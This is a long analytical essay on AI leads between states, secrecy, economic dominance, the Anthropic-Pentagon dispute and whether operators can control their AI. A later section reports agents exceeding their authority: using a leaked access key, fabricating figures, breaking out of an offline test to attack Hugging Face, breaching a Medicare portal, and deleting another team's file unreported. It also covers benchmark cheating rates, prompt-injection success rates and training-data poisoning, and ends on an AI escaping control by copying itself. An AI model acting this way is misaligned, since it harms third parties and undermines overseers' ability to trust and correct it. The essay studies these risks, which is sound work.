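The British signals agency GCHQ lost a secret when outside researchers discovered it independently. In 1970 one of its staff, James Ellis, worked out that two people could communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, essentially the one now known as RSA, and Malcolm Williamson found another a year later. GCHQ did not acknowledge this work until 1997. But in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea in the United States, and in 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented RSA, all without knowing of the British work.

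GCHQ's lead on RSA lasted about four years, and there is no public evidence that it gained much from them. The computers of the time were too slow to make the method convenient. Secrecy kept the method from spies and journalists, but other mathematicians found it by working on the same problem.

AI could make such secrets much shorter-lived. Suppose five rival groups work independently, and each would take ten years on average to make a discovery, with the timing down to chance. The first group to succeed would do so after two years on average. If AI lets every group work ten times faster, that average falls to about ten weeks.

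Recent discoveries fit this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in the same month, and their models separately found the weaknesses in internet cryptography. Both are American companies with similar models, so a Chinese developer would probably take longer. But if a discovery came easily to the leader's AI, a rival can probably repeat it once its own AI reaches the same level, roughly the length of the lead later. A discovery that also required luck, secret data or years of laboratory work would be harder to repeat.

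### When a lead grows

A lead can also widen, if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Suppose the rival is six months behind at the normal pace of progress, and the leader's AI then makes its research several times faster. After t months,

gap = 6 + (s − r)t

where s is the leader's speed and r is the rival's, both as multiples of the normal pace. The gap is measured in months of normal progress.

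| What happens over the next six months | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leader works twice as fast | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Leader works four times as fast | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| Leader works four times as fast, rival twice as fast | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| Leader works four times as fast, rival steals its model at the end | 24 | 6, plus the theft | Close to 0 |

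In the third case, the rival has reached the point where the leader sped up. If the rival's research also becomes four times faster, it will still be six months behind, but that gap will amount to two years of progress at the normal pace. In July thezvi made the same point about Chinese models, writing that they were fewer months behind than before but that "the months are denser now".

In March 2025, METR reported that the length of tasks AI could manage was doubling about every seven months, so a developer seven months behind would have AI that could manage tasks half as long as the leader's. METR now measures a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the same developer's AI could manage tasks only about a quarter as long.

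The possible doubling of research speed at Anthropic corresponds to the second row of the table. Larger gains may face the same kind of bottleneck as weapons development, because experiments have to wait for scarce chips. Progress would also slow if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI might escape some of these limits by inventing more efficient training methods, which would help it invent still better ones. They are unsure whether those gains would soon diminish.

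They also question how large a gap one state would need to dominate another. If AI capability rises through many small levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, a leader's speed matters more than being first, and theft is more damaging because a single theft could undo years' worth of accelerated progress.

Even if the leader's AI research ran at four times the normal pace for six months, its shipyards and missile factories would have had only six months to use the better AI.

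### What secrecy costs

A company that keeps its best model secret makes no money from it, although it needs revenue to pay for chips. It also learns less about how the model fails, because far fewer people use it.

Elbaum suggests a compromise in which the Pentagon would station staff inside AI companies. When the staff saw an important new capability, the armed forces would get exclusive access to it for a period before its public release. This would lengthen the lead, but delaying the release by a few months would achieve little if certification still took a year, so Elbaum also wants a much faster process for adapting new models to military use.

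Secrecy can make a project more dangerous to the people working on it. During the Manhattan Project, workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did not know enough about the material they were handling to store it safely. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed on a visit that they risked accidentally setting off a chain reaction. The army then had to let the physicist Richard Feynman explain the danger to the workers. A secret AI project would similarly have fewer outsiders able to notice its mistakes.

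Secrecy also slows adoption, since troops cannot practise with equipment they are not allowed to know about. The US Air Force had F-117 stealth aircraft ready for operations in 1983 but did not acknowledge them until 1988. In the years between, the pilots flew only at night, from a remote base in Nevada, and most other units could not plan or train with them. In the formula for time alone, secrecy protects L but increases A.

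Secrecy also has a political drawback. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race encourages developers to hide research that the public needs to know about to debate the risks and hold developers to account.

### Can a large project stay hidden?

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, yet the United States kept it hidden from Germany and Japan. It could not hide the project from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He took this secrecy as a sign that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, and wrote to warn Stalin.

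A secret project to build the world's largest AI model would face similar problems. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes, and satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the memory those chips use, so a very large order would be hard to hide from them. Rivals might also notice if well-known researchers stopped publishing or changed jobs at the same time. A state could spread the work over several smaller sites, but it would still need the chips and the people.

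A data centre's activity is much easier to hide than the building itself. From outside, a centre training a new model may look much like one answering customers' questions. A state could therefore run a secret project inside a publicly known commercial data centre.

A single breakthrough might leave no outward sign. The attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost Anthropic about $100,000. If all of that had been spent renting chips at $3 an hour each, a data centre with 100,000 chips could have done the work in about 20 minutes. Pruet and colleagues think that advances made in even a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to detect. They add that rivals used to be able to follow some of each other's scientific progress because it required so many people and so much money, and that this helped keep relations stable.

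Rivals would be more likely to notice a government acting on a discovery than the discovery itself. A government that had learned to break a common code might hurry to stop using it, which could alert rivals, much as Google and Mozilla drew attention to P-256 by abandoning it. Anything that needs new hardware, such as a network for tracking submarines, would be even harder to hide.

The leader faces the same uncertainty about its rivals. Qian found that people in Washington wanted a larger lead over China but could not say how large would be enough. Although tests consistently show Chinese models months behind, some Americans worry that China has a hidden advantage that will soon help it move faster. Qian considers most of the supposed advantages, such as abundant electricity and data, exaggerated or irrelevant. But the tests cover only public models, so they cannot rule out that China has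 a more capable model it is keeping secret.

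## When a lead becomes dominance, and who holds it

Most technological leads shrink as rivals copy the leader. A lead in AI might instead grow if the leader spent the extra income it brought on more chips and better AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models when this would happen. The title refers to a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower can no longer afford to close the gap. The report leaves open whether the richer side could turn such wealth into military or political control.

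### RAND's model of a growing lead

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have for running it. Each gap tends to shrink as the follower copies technology and builds data centres, but each can also widen the others. Better AI has more uses, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use.

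When hardware is plentiful, the core of the model is two equations:

yearly change in x = βz − ax

yearly change in z = ρx − bz

Here x is the leader's advantage in AI quality and z is its advantage in use, both expressed as logarithms. If neither advantage reinforced the other, x would shrink at rate a and z at rate b. β is how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI encourages wider use. If a and b are positive, the lead grows only when βρ is greater than ab.

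In one of Sytsma's examples, AI progress stalls. Both a and b are 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so βρ (0.005) is far below ab (0.0625), and the follower catches up. In another, a and b are 0.2 but β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ (0.81) is far above ab (0.04), and the leader pulls away even though its AI is only about as productive as a human worker.

If a is negative, the advantage in quality compounds, because better AI speeds up research on the next AI. This is an intelligence explosion, and the lead grows however strong or weak the other links are.

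A shortage of chips slows the leader at first but can later protect it. If the leader had 100 times the follower's annual income and spent a tenth of it on hardware, its hardware budget would be ten times the follower's entire income.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of three months to two years. In about 21 percent of runs, the gap tended to close. In 28 percent, it tended to grow slowly, and the leader ended up on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower. In 51 percent, the leader became at least 100 times richer, which means it grew about 26 percentage points a year faster. A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly affected whether it closed.

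These percentages depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the model's inputs, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma let the technology gap's own growth rate vary evenly from −0.3 to 0.5. The rate was therefore positive in about five runs in eight, which built an intelligence explosion into them. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, only 82 produced a hundredfold gap, nearly all through reinvestment in hardware.

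The result therefore depends mostly on whether using AI to speed up AI research produces improvements faster than rivals can copy them. The evidence so far is ambiguous, because the gap between Chinese and American models, measured in months, has stayed fairly steady, but each month may now bring more progress.

A follower has the best chance of catching up if technology spreads quickly, if the leader learns little from using AI, or if the follower acts early. Sytsma tested a package of measures that restricted the leader's chips, supply chains and construction once the leader was five times richer than the follower. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 percent of those with one. A follower might struggle to impose such measures. Today the United States, the leader, imposes most of the chip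 restrictions, though China, the follower, can retaliate to some extent through its control of rare earths.

The model assumes that AI can replace human labour in every job, that its owners stay in control of it, and that the rates stay constant. Sytsma notes that if followers copied faster as they fell further behind, the gap could level off at a very large size instead of growing forever.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

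Some researchers argue that a country could come to dominate the world economy by growing faster than others, without attacking anyone. If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, one that starts 50 percent larger stays 50 percent larger. But if AI and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can use its output to build more AI and robots, which produce more output and improve the technology. Growth could then be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

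At 3 percent growth, an economy that is 50 percent larger is about 14 years ahead. Suppose both countries follow the same accelerating path, with the smaller one always 14 years behind. Once the leader's economy has been doubling every two years for 14 years, it has doubled seven times since it was the follower's current size, so it is 128 times larger. The table gives the leader's size relative to the follower for different delays, assuming the leader has grown at the stated pace throughout the delay.

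| Time the leader's economy takes to double | Follower 14 years behind | Follower 2 years behind | Follower 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3 percent growth) | 1.5 times | 1.06 times | 1.02 times |
| 7 years | 4 times | 1.2 times | 1.06 times |
| 2 years | 128 times | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 16,384 times | 4 times | 1.5 times |

A seven-month lead, about the average gap between American and Chinese AI models, would make the leader's economy 128 times the size of the follower's only if the leader's economy doubled every month.

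Imitation is a serious objection to the idea of a runaway lead because it shortens the follower's delay. American companies would want to sell their AI and their new machines abroad, where foreign engineers could study them. To prevent this, the government would have to ban profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Those who expect a runaway lead reply that human engineers would take as long as ever to copy a product, which would be obsolete by the time they finished. This reply is strong if the follower has no comparable AI, but much weaker if the follower has AI that is only a few months behind the leader's and can do the copying.

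Trade also makes dominance harder, because countries that trade freely grow together. If the United States, with about a quarter of world output, cut the others off, they could form a bloc with the remaining three-quarters. It would probably need more than half of world output to cut them off without putting itself at a disadvantage. Britain offers a rough precedent for such a rise, as its share of world output grew about eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

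Physical bottlenecks make a purely national boom even harder. No country can produce advanced chips alone. The machines that print the finest circuits come from the Dutch company ASML, and most of the best chips come from factories in Taiwan. Most of the world's mines, factories and skilled workers are also outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by directing German factories, but the new robots would be in Germany, which could tax them.

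A leader might escape some of these limits by claiming resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected more of it in space could make a temporary lead permanent. But a country with 60 percent of world output might get only about 60 percent of those resources, especially if other countries understood what was at stake.

The argument is therefore more plausible for an alliance that includes the main chipmakers than for one country. Even an alliance would have to stop its own companies from sharing what they knew, probably for years.

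### Computing power as the new oil

In an economy of this kind, much of the workforce would be AI running on chips. Inference compute would limit how much work a country could do, much as oil limited how far a twentieth-century army could drive. If each chip could run one AI engineer, a country with a million chips would have five times as many AI engineers as a rival with an equally good model but only 200,000 chips.

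That is the ratio between the United States and China in Segal's figures for May 2025, in which all other countries together have only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing. The figures are more than a year old and include computers used for training, so they are only a rough guide to who could run the most AI today.

Computing differs from oil in ways that affect how a state could use it as a weapon. Chips last for years, so a country that can no longer buy new ones can keep using those it has. But if the world's computing doubled every year, that country's share would fall by three-quarters in two years. A government also cannot store computing in a reserve, because unused chip time is lost, so it can only take over data centres that were doing other work.

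More efficient software can partly make up for having fewer chips. A country with a fifth of its rival's chips could match that rival if its models needed only a fifth as much computing for the same work, though the rival would try to copy the improvement.

Governments could also spend far more than companies do now. Sytsma reports that spending on cloud infrastructure was running at about $410 billion a year in late 2025, roughly 0.4 percent of world output. The model's upper limit, meant to represent a wartime effort, is 10 percent.

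### Being first and adopting widely

Historically, the country that invented a technology has not always gained the most from it. The British chemist William Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1914 German companies produced most of the world's synthetic dyes. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories did not get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920. The United States overtook Britain as an industrial power while much of the leading science was still European, partly by training many engineers and spreading machine tools across many industries.

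This pattern fits Ding and Dafoe's argument that such technologies strengthen armed forces only after a delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on it to question whether AGI would quickly bring military dominance. If military strength depends on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, slow progress in robotics would hold back even a country with the best AI. They suggest that dominance might require a sudden lead large enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent, and they leave open whether anyone could get one.

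Sytsma's model gives adoption similar weight, because income depends on AI quality and use together. If the leader's AI made each unit of labour twice as productive, but the follower used AI to make its workforce twice as large, their incomes would be equal.

However, unlike electric motors, AI might be able to redesign the factories that use it. It could rewrite old software, plan new production lines and train staff, which would shorten the delay between invention and use. The history of electricity is therefore good evidence about AI that still needs people to install it, but weaker evidence about AI that can do most of that work itself. Even then, a follower could use its own slightly older AI to shorten the delay in the same way.

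### Governments and the companies they depend on

Even a large national lead may not belong to the national government. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive strategic advantage requires one agent, which may be a group, to control the leading AI. In the United States, private companies run the strongest systems. Segal reports that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the government budgeted about $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in the following fiscal year. Governments understood nuclear physics, space flight and the internet from the start because they paid for much of the early work, but they now learn what AI can do largely from the companies selling it.

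The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest test so far of who decides how a state uses such AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) traces its origins. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. US forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the raid that captured Maduro. Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to limit that use. They wanted AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes".

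Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current AI was too unreliable for such weapons. According to the German broadcaster DW, a Pentagon spokesman replied that the military had no interest in either use. The quarrel was therefore mainly about who could set the limits. Hegseth argued that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use its missiles, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

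The Free Press Journal's *We Cannot In Good Conscience Accede To Their Request* says officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Amodei pointed out that the government was calling his company both a security risk and essential to national security. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to bar military contractors from working with the company.

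Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions under different laws. In August, Judge Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's evidence "slim". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the ban, which does not suggest that it really feared sabotage.

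On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, but the appeals court decided that the law in its own case does not. The Pentagon only had to show a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation. Its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court probably will.

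Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that commanders need to know what their tools will do and can't be sure of this if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Critics answer that a use may be lawful simply because no law yet prohibits it. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress has not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a human to approve each target.

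Contracts offer limited protection. OpenAI said its own agreement with the Pentagon ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes that when asked what it would do if the government broke the terms, OpenAI answered that it could end the contract. A company may also struggle to detect a violation on a classified network.

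In practice, a company's power seems to depend on its lead over domestic competitors. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Pentagon has replaced Claude in nearly all the military systems that used it and put a new Google model into service within four days of its release. The NSA, however, kept using Mythos because officials thought it would be hard to replace. If one company had the only AI able to design a new class of weapon, the government would have to accept the company's terms or take control of the company. Having three suppliers to choose from makes both outcomes less likely.

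### The danger of a small group in control

Whoever controls such AI could also use it to seize power in their own country. Segal warns that companies with superintelligence might do this through cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons. A president or a general with loyal AI systems could try the same.

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers, officials and analysts. A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. If a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, its chance of staying secret is about one in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people to 20,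 the chance rises to 82 percent.

A government funded by oil revenue depends less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. A government whose economy and army ran on AI might need its citizens even less.

An AI that refuses some orders could replace part of the lost protection, but such refusals led the appeals court to accept that Claude might be a risk to military operations. A model that never refuses is more useful both to a legitimate commander and to someone planning a coup, while a model's refusals give power to whoever writes its restrictions. A government could reduce both risks by using several suppliers, requiring more than one institution to approve changes to a model's restrictions, and giving courts and legislators records of how officials use it. These measures all involve more people, which makes the project harder to keep secret from rivals.

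A company would find it much harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. The world's buildings, machines and other physical capital are worth very roughly $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of factories and robots would have to double them nine times to overtake everyone else. If its monopoly on the best AI lasted nine months, the company would have to double them every month without the government stopping it.

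### Allies and smaller states

A leading country's allies depend on both its government and its companies. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign citizens from using Anthropic's most powerful model. The ban covered some of the engineers who had developed the model. The government lifted the ban two weeks later without a public explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer says that such controls could push European countries towards Chinese models.

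Allies that make something the leader cannot replace are in a better position. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all supply essential parts of the chip industry, and could ask for guaranteed access to the best AI in return. Most smaller states have no such product. Europe produced only three notable AI models in 2024, by Segal's count, against 40 in the United States and 15 in China. Many of these smaller states hope that using AI well will matter as much as inventing it. The history of electricity supports that hope, as long as they can get enough computing power.

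Joining the leading bloc also carries a long-term risk. If 51 of 100 equally rich countries form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing then prevents 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. A small ally therefore has reason to ask for binding guarantees before it helps the bloc shut out its rivals, when the larger members still need its factories and market.

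## Whether the holder controls the AI

A company, government or alliance that leads in AI benefits only if its AI pursues its aims. Better weapons, codebreaking and skilful bargaining all depend on control, meaning that the AI reliably does what its legitimate operators intend and that they can stop it.

### Errors, disobedience and tampering

Control can fail in three ways. An AI may make mistakes while trying to follow its instructions, like the chatbot that mistook a Chinese ship's cargo for nuclear components. It may act outside its instructions, by finishing a task in a way its operators forbade or, in the extreme case, by pursuing its own aims. Or someone may tamper with it, either an outsider who hides commands in a document it reads or an insider who corrupts its training.

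Testing helps most against unreliable work, because ordinary errors should appear about as often in realistic tests as in use. A saboteur, however, could make a model misbehave only in particular circumstances, such as a war over Taiwan, so years of reliable peacetime use would be weak evidence that nobody had tampered with it.

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the two sides worried about different failures. Defense One reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it tricked its military users. An Anthropic official worried most that the company had never validated its model for compiling target lists.

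### What agents did in 2026

By 16 October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents acting outside their instructions, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the last four "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes some of the cases published in September. One model was asked for earnings figures for a California county. It found an access key exposed online and used it without permission. It still could not get the figures, so it made them up and presented them as real. Another model had the right answer to a question about lakes, but its instructions called for a web source, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.

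*OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that none of the six September cases had significant consequences. A more serious incident came to light in July. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay offline during a hacking test got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

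In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

These cases prove that agents sometimes exceed their authority and that a leading developer can take months to notice. They do not show how often agents do this, because OpenAI prioritizes cases that reveal something new, and outsiders do not know how many tasks its agents completed without trouble.

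### How often agents cheat

Controlled tests give a better idea of how often AI agents break rules. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) set agents hacking tasks in a simulated network, with rules about what they could attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by AISI in July 2026, reports that every model tested sometimes tried to break the rules. A configuration error made one test impossible, and the model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training matters more than raw ability.

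The security company Gray Swan (2026) published a wider comparison in December. It sells private tests to AI developers but funds its public ones itself. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, testing each variant five times. An agent counted as cheating if it interfered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

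| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1 percent each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0 to 19.5 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1 percent |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1 percent |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8 percent |

Because the sample is small, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be due to chance.

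Even a low rate of cheating matters in a long project. An agent that cheats on 0.8 percent of tasks, independently each time, has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 4.1 percent, the chance is 98 percent. These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary work, where many tasks offer no tempting shortcut.

### From tests to military use

AISI's tests resemble a military task fairly closely. A cyber command also tells its hackers to attack one network and leave others alone, and an AI agent that ignored this instruction could disable a neutral country's hospital or enter a nuclear power's warning system. Such a breach could also cause diplomatic problems. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack after the Medicare breach, but if an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese military network, China would have had to decide whether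 the US government had ordered it.

This evidence does not establish how a military system would behave, because armed forces can keep an agent on a closed network, limit what it can do and require an officer's approval for each attack. In most of these cases, the agents were trying to complete a task their operators had given them, which is very different from plotting against those operators. However, Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously, so cheating may be a warning of worse problems.

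Military use also adds a danger that most office work lacks, because an enemy writes some of what the AI reads. An intelligence agency might ask an agent to sort through thousands of captured files, any of which could contain hidden instructions. Gray Swan also tested this kind of attack. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7 percent against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 percent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's newest models resist hidden instructions well but cheat more than OpenAI's, so a government choosing a model would have to test for both weaknesses.

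Insiders can do more lasting damage. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1 to 5 percent of the training data was enough to make models dishonest on unrelated subjects. An outsider would struggle to plant that much in the huge text collections used to train a large model. But if an armed force used 20,000 examples to adapt a model to its needs, one employee could write the 200 that make up 1 percent.

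### The cost of checking

A state that doubts its AI can check the work by hand, test it slowly or take it on trust. Checking and testing take time, which reduces the AI's advantage. If an AI produces in one week a design that would have taken engineers a year, but the engineers need three months to check it, the work goes about four times as fast instead of 52 times.

How much of an AI's work a state needs to check depends on the kind of failure it fears. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 parts of a weapon's software and 50 contain ordinary errors. Engineers who inspect 100 parts at random will almost certainly find at least one error and know there is a problem. If a saboteur has instead put a flaw in just one part, the same inspection has only a 10 percent chance of finding it. The engineers would have to inspect 950 parts to have a 95 percent chance.

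Cheating by AI models already creates extra work for the people who test them. AISI reviews records of its tests by hand before publishing results, because models do not reliably admit to cheating when asked. It says these reviews slow its work. It also says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. NIST, the US standards agency, also used human reviewers to confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, and warned that it might have missed others.

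A second AI can do some of the checking, but two models trained on the same corrupted data could both overlook the same flaw.

Checking also shortens the time a state has a new capability to itself. Suppose a state has a seven-month lead over an equally quick rival and spends six months on extra checks. If the rival skipped those checks, it could field its own version one month after the leader, though with a higher risk that the weapon would fail. Each side therefore has a reason to trust its AI more than the evidence justifies.

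A holder that doubts its control of an AI can rely most safely on results that a machine can check. Nobody has to trust Claude to accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis it helped produce, because a computer has verified every line. A code-breaker can likewise confirm that a recovered key opens the messages. Attack software needs more care, because a successful test shows that it breaks into the target but not that it does nothing else.

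A war plan is at the other extreme, because it can be fully tested only in war. In Lalwani's hypothetical, the AI that had located China's nuclear weapons would have to be both accurate and loyal, and a president could not easily confirm either. Pledges to keep humans in charge of military decisions help less if those humans cannot judge the AI's recommendations.

### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

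A superintelligence would raise the stakes much further. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the case for racing to build one as an argument against doing so. People who want the United States to get there first usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. They conclude that a race would risk war, a dangerous concentration of power at home and loss of control. The argument about control has five steps:

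1. To give a decisive advantage, a superintelligence must be able to overpower the armed forces of a great power, including its nuclear deterrent.
2. If its maker lost control of it, the maker's own forces could not stop it either.
3. The advantage must also arrive quickly. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see the result coming and either keep up or interfere.
4. Fast progress leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that work on one system may fail on a far more capable one.
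5. A race shortens the time further and draws people and money away from safety research.

The assumption that makes the prize so valuable therefore also makes losing control of the AI more damaging and more likely. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

Sceptics such as Fearon and Weisiger reject the first step because they doubt that any AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. But rejecting it also removes the main reason to race. The argument is less effective against someone who expects a large advantage but not dominance. That person can still want the United States to lead and regard a loss of control as a serious accident that the country would survive.

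The second step equates the AI's power with its owner's power. Designing a new interceptor does not give an AI control of the interceptors, which soldiers may operate with ordinary computers. The AI could turn them on its owner only by taking control of them or persuading people to help. This protection weakens as the state lets AI run its weapons and factories. A state in a hurry would have strong reasons to do that, because much of the expected advantage comes from speed.

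RAND's economic model broadly supports the third step, at least for wealth, because the leader rarely became overwhelmingly richer without an intelligence explosion.

There is less evidence for the fourth step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that control is a worry because developers reward an AI for what it does without knowing why it does it, and because almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. However, the cheating rate fell from 14.1 percent in Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent in Opus 5.5, so more capable AI can also be better behaved. Such results are only weak evidence about a system that no human could supervise closely. AI might also speed up safety research,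 but AISI lists safety research among the fields where success is hard to verify.

The fifth step is plausible but not guaranteed. Rendall and colleagues argue that it is faster and easier to build AGI without regard for safety. Yet customers and generals also want an AI that follows instructions. The seven models that cheated least all came from two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, OpenAI itself said in September that the industry had not solved alignment, which means making AI pursue the intended aims, well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

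### A lead as time for safety

Those who favour racing can accept much of this and still want to be ahead. Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead lets a country slow down at the critical moment. With a seven-month lead, the United States could spend three months on safety and still be four months ahead. A country level with its rival would fall behind if it paused at all, and it would have no say in how careful the rival was.

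This is a good argument for having a lead, but it depends on the leader being willing to use it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it intends to dominate AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also object that the plan assumes China would not attack before the United States finished. The lead might also be too short. If the safety work took two years, a seven-month lead would not be enough, but a government under pressure might decide that seven months of work was sufficient.

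Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing would be rational for a government that cares only about its own survival. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it races, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races because that carries half the risk of holding back.

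The answer depends on two of the example's assumptions. The first is that American restraint wouldn't change China's chance of building superintelligence. Restraint might make China less eager, and if the chance fell from 20 percent to 5 percent, holding back would be safer. The second is that defeat is as bad as extinction. If defeat counts as 100 units of harm and extinction as 300, and China would have the same 10 percent chance of losing control, racing has an expected harm of 30 (10 percent of 300). Holding back has an expected harm of 24, because China has a 20 percent chance of building the AI and the average harm if it does is 120.

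Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer mutual restraint if they understood the dangers. In their illustration, restraint by both is worth 10 to each, and a race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. It then makes sense for a country to hold back if the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine. But this result depends on winning alone being a poor outcome. A government confident of controlling its AI might value winning alone at 12, and would then race whatever its rival did. Evidence about control could therefore change a government's policy even if the military balance stayed the same.

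### Deterring an AI that no state controls

If a powerful AI escaped control, the threats that restrain governments might not work on it. Generous and colleagues point out that deterrence requires an opponent that can perceive a threat, weigh the costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. An uncontrolled AI might not share the incentives that make people do this. If it could copy itself and secure its own computing power and electricity, sanctions, lawsuits and even bombing might lose their effect.

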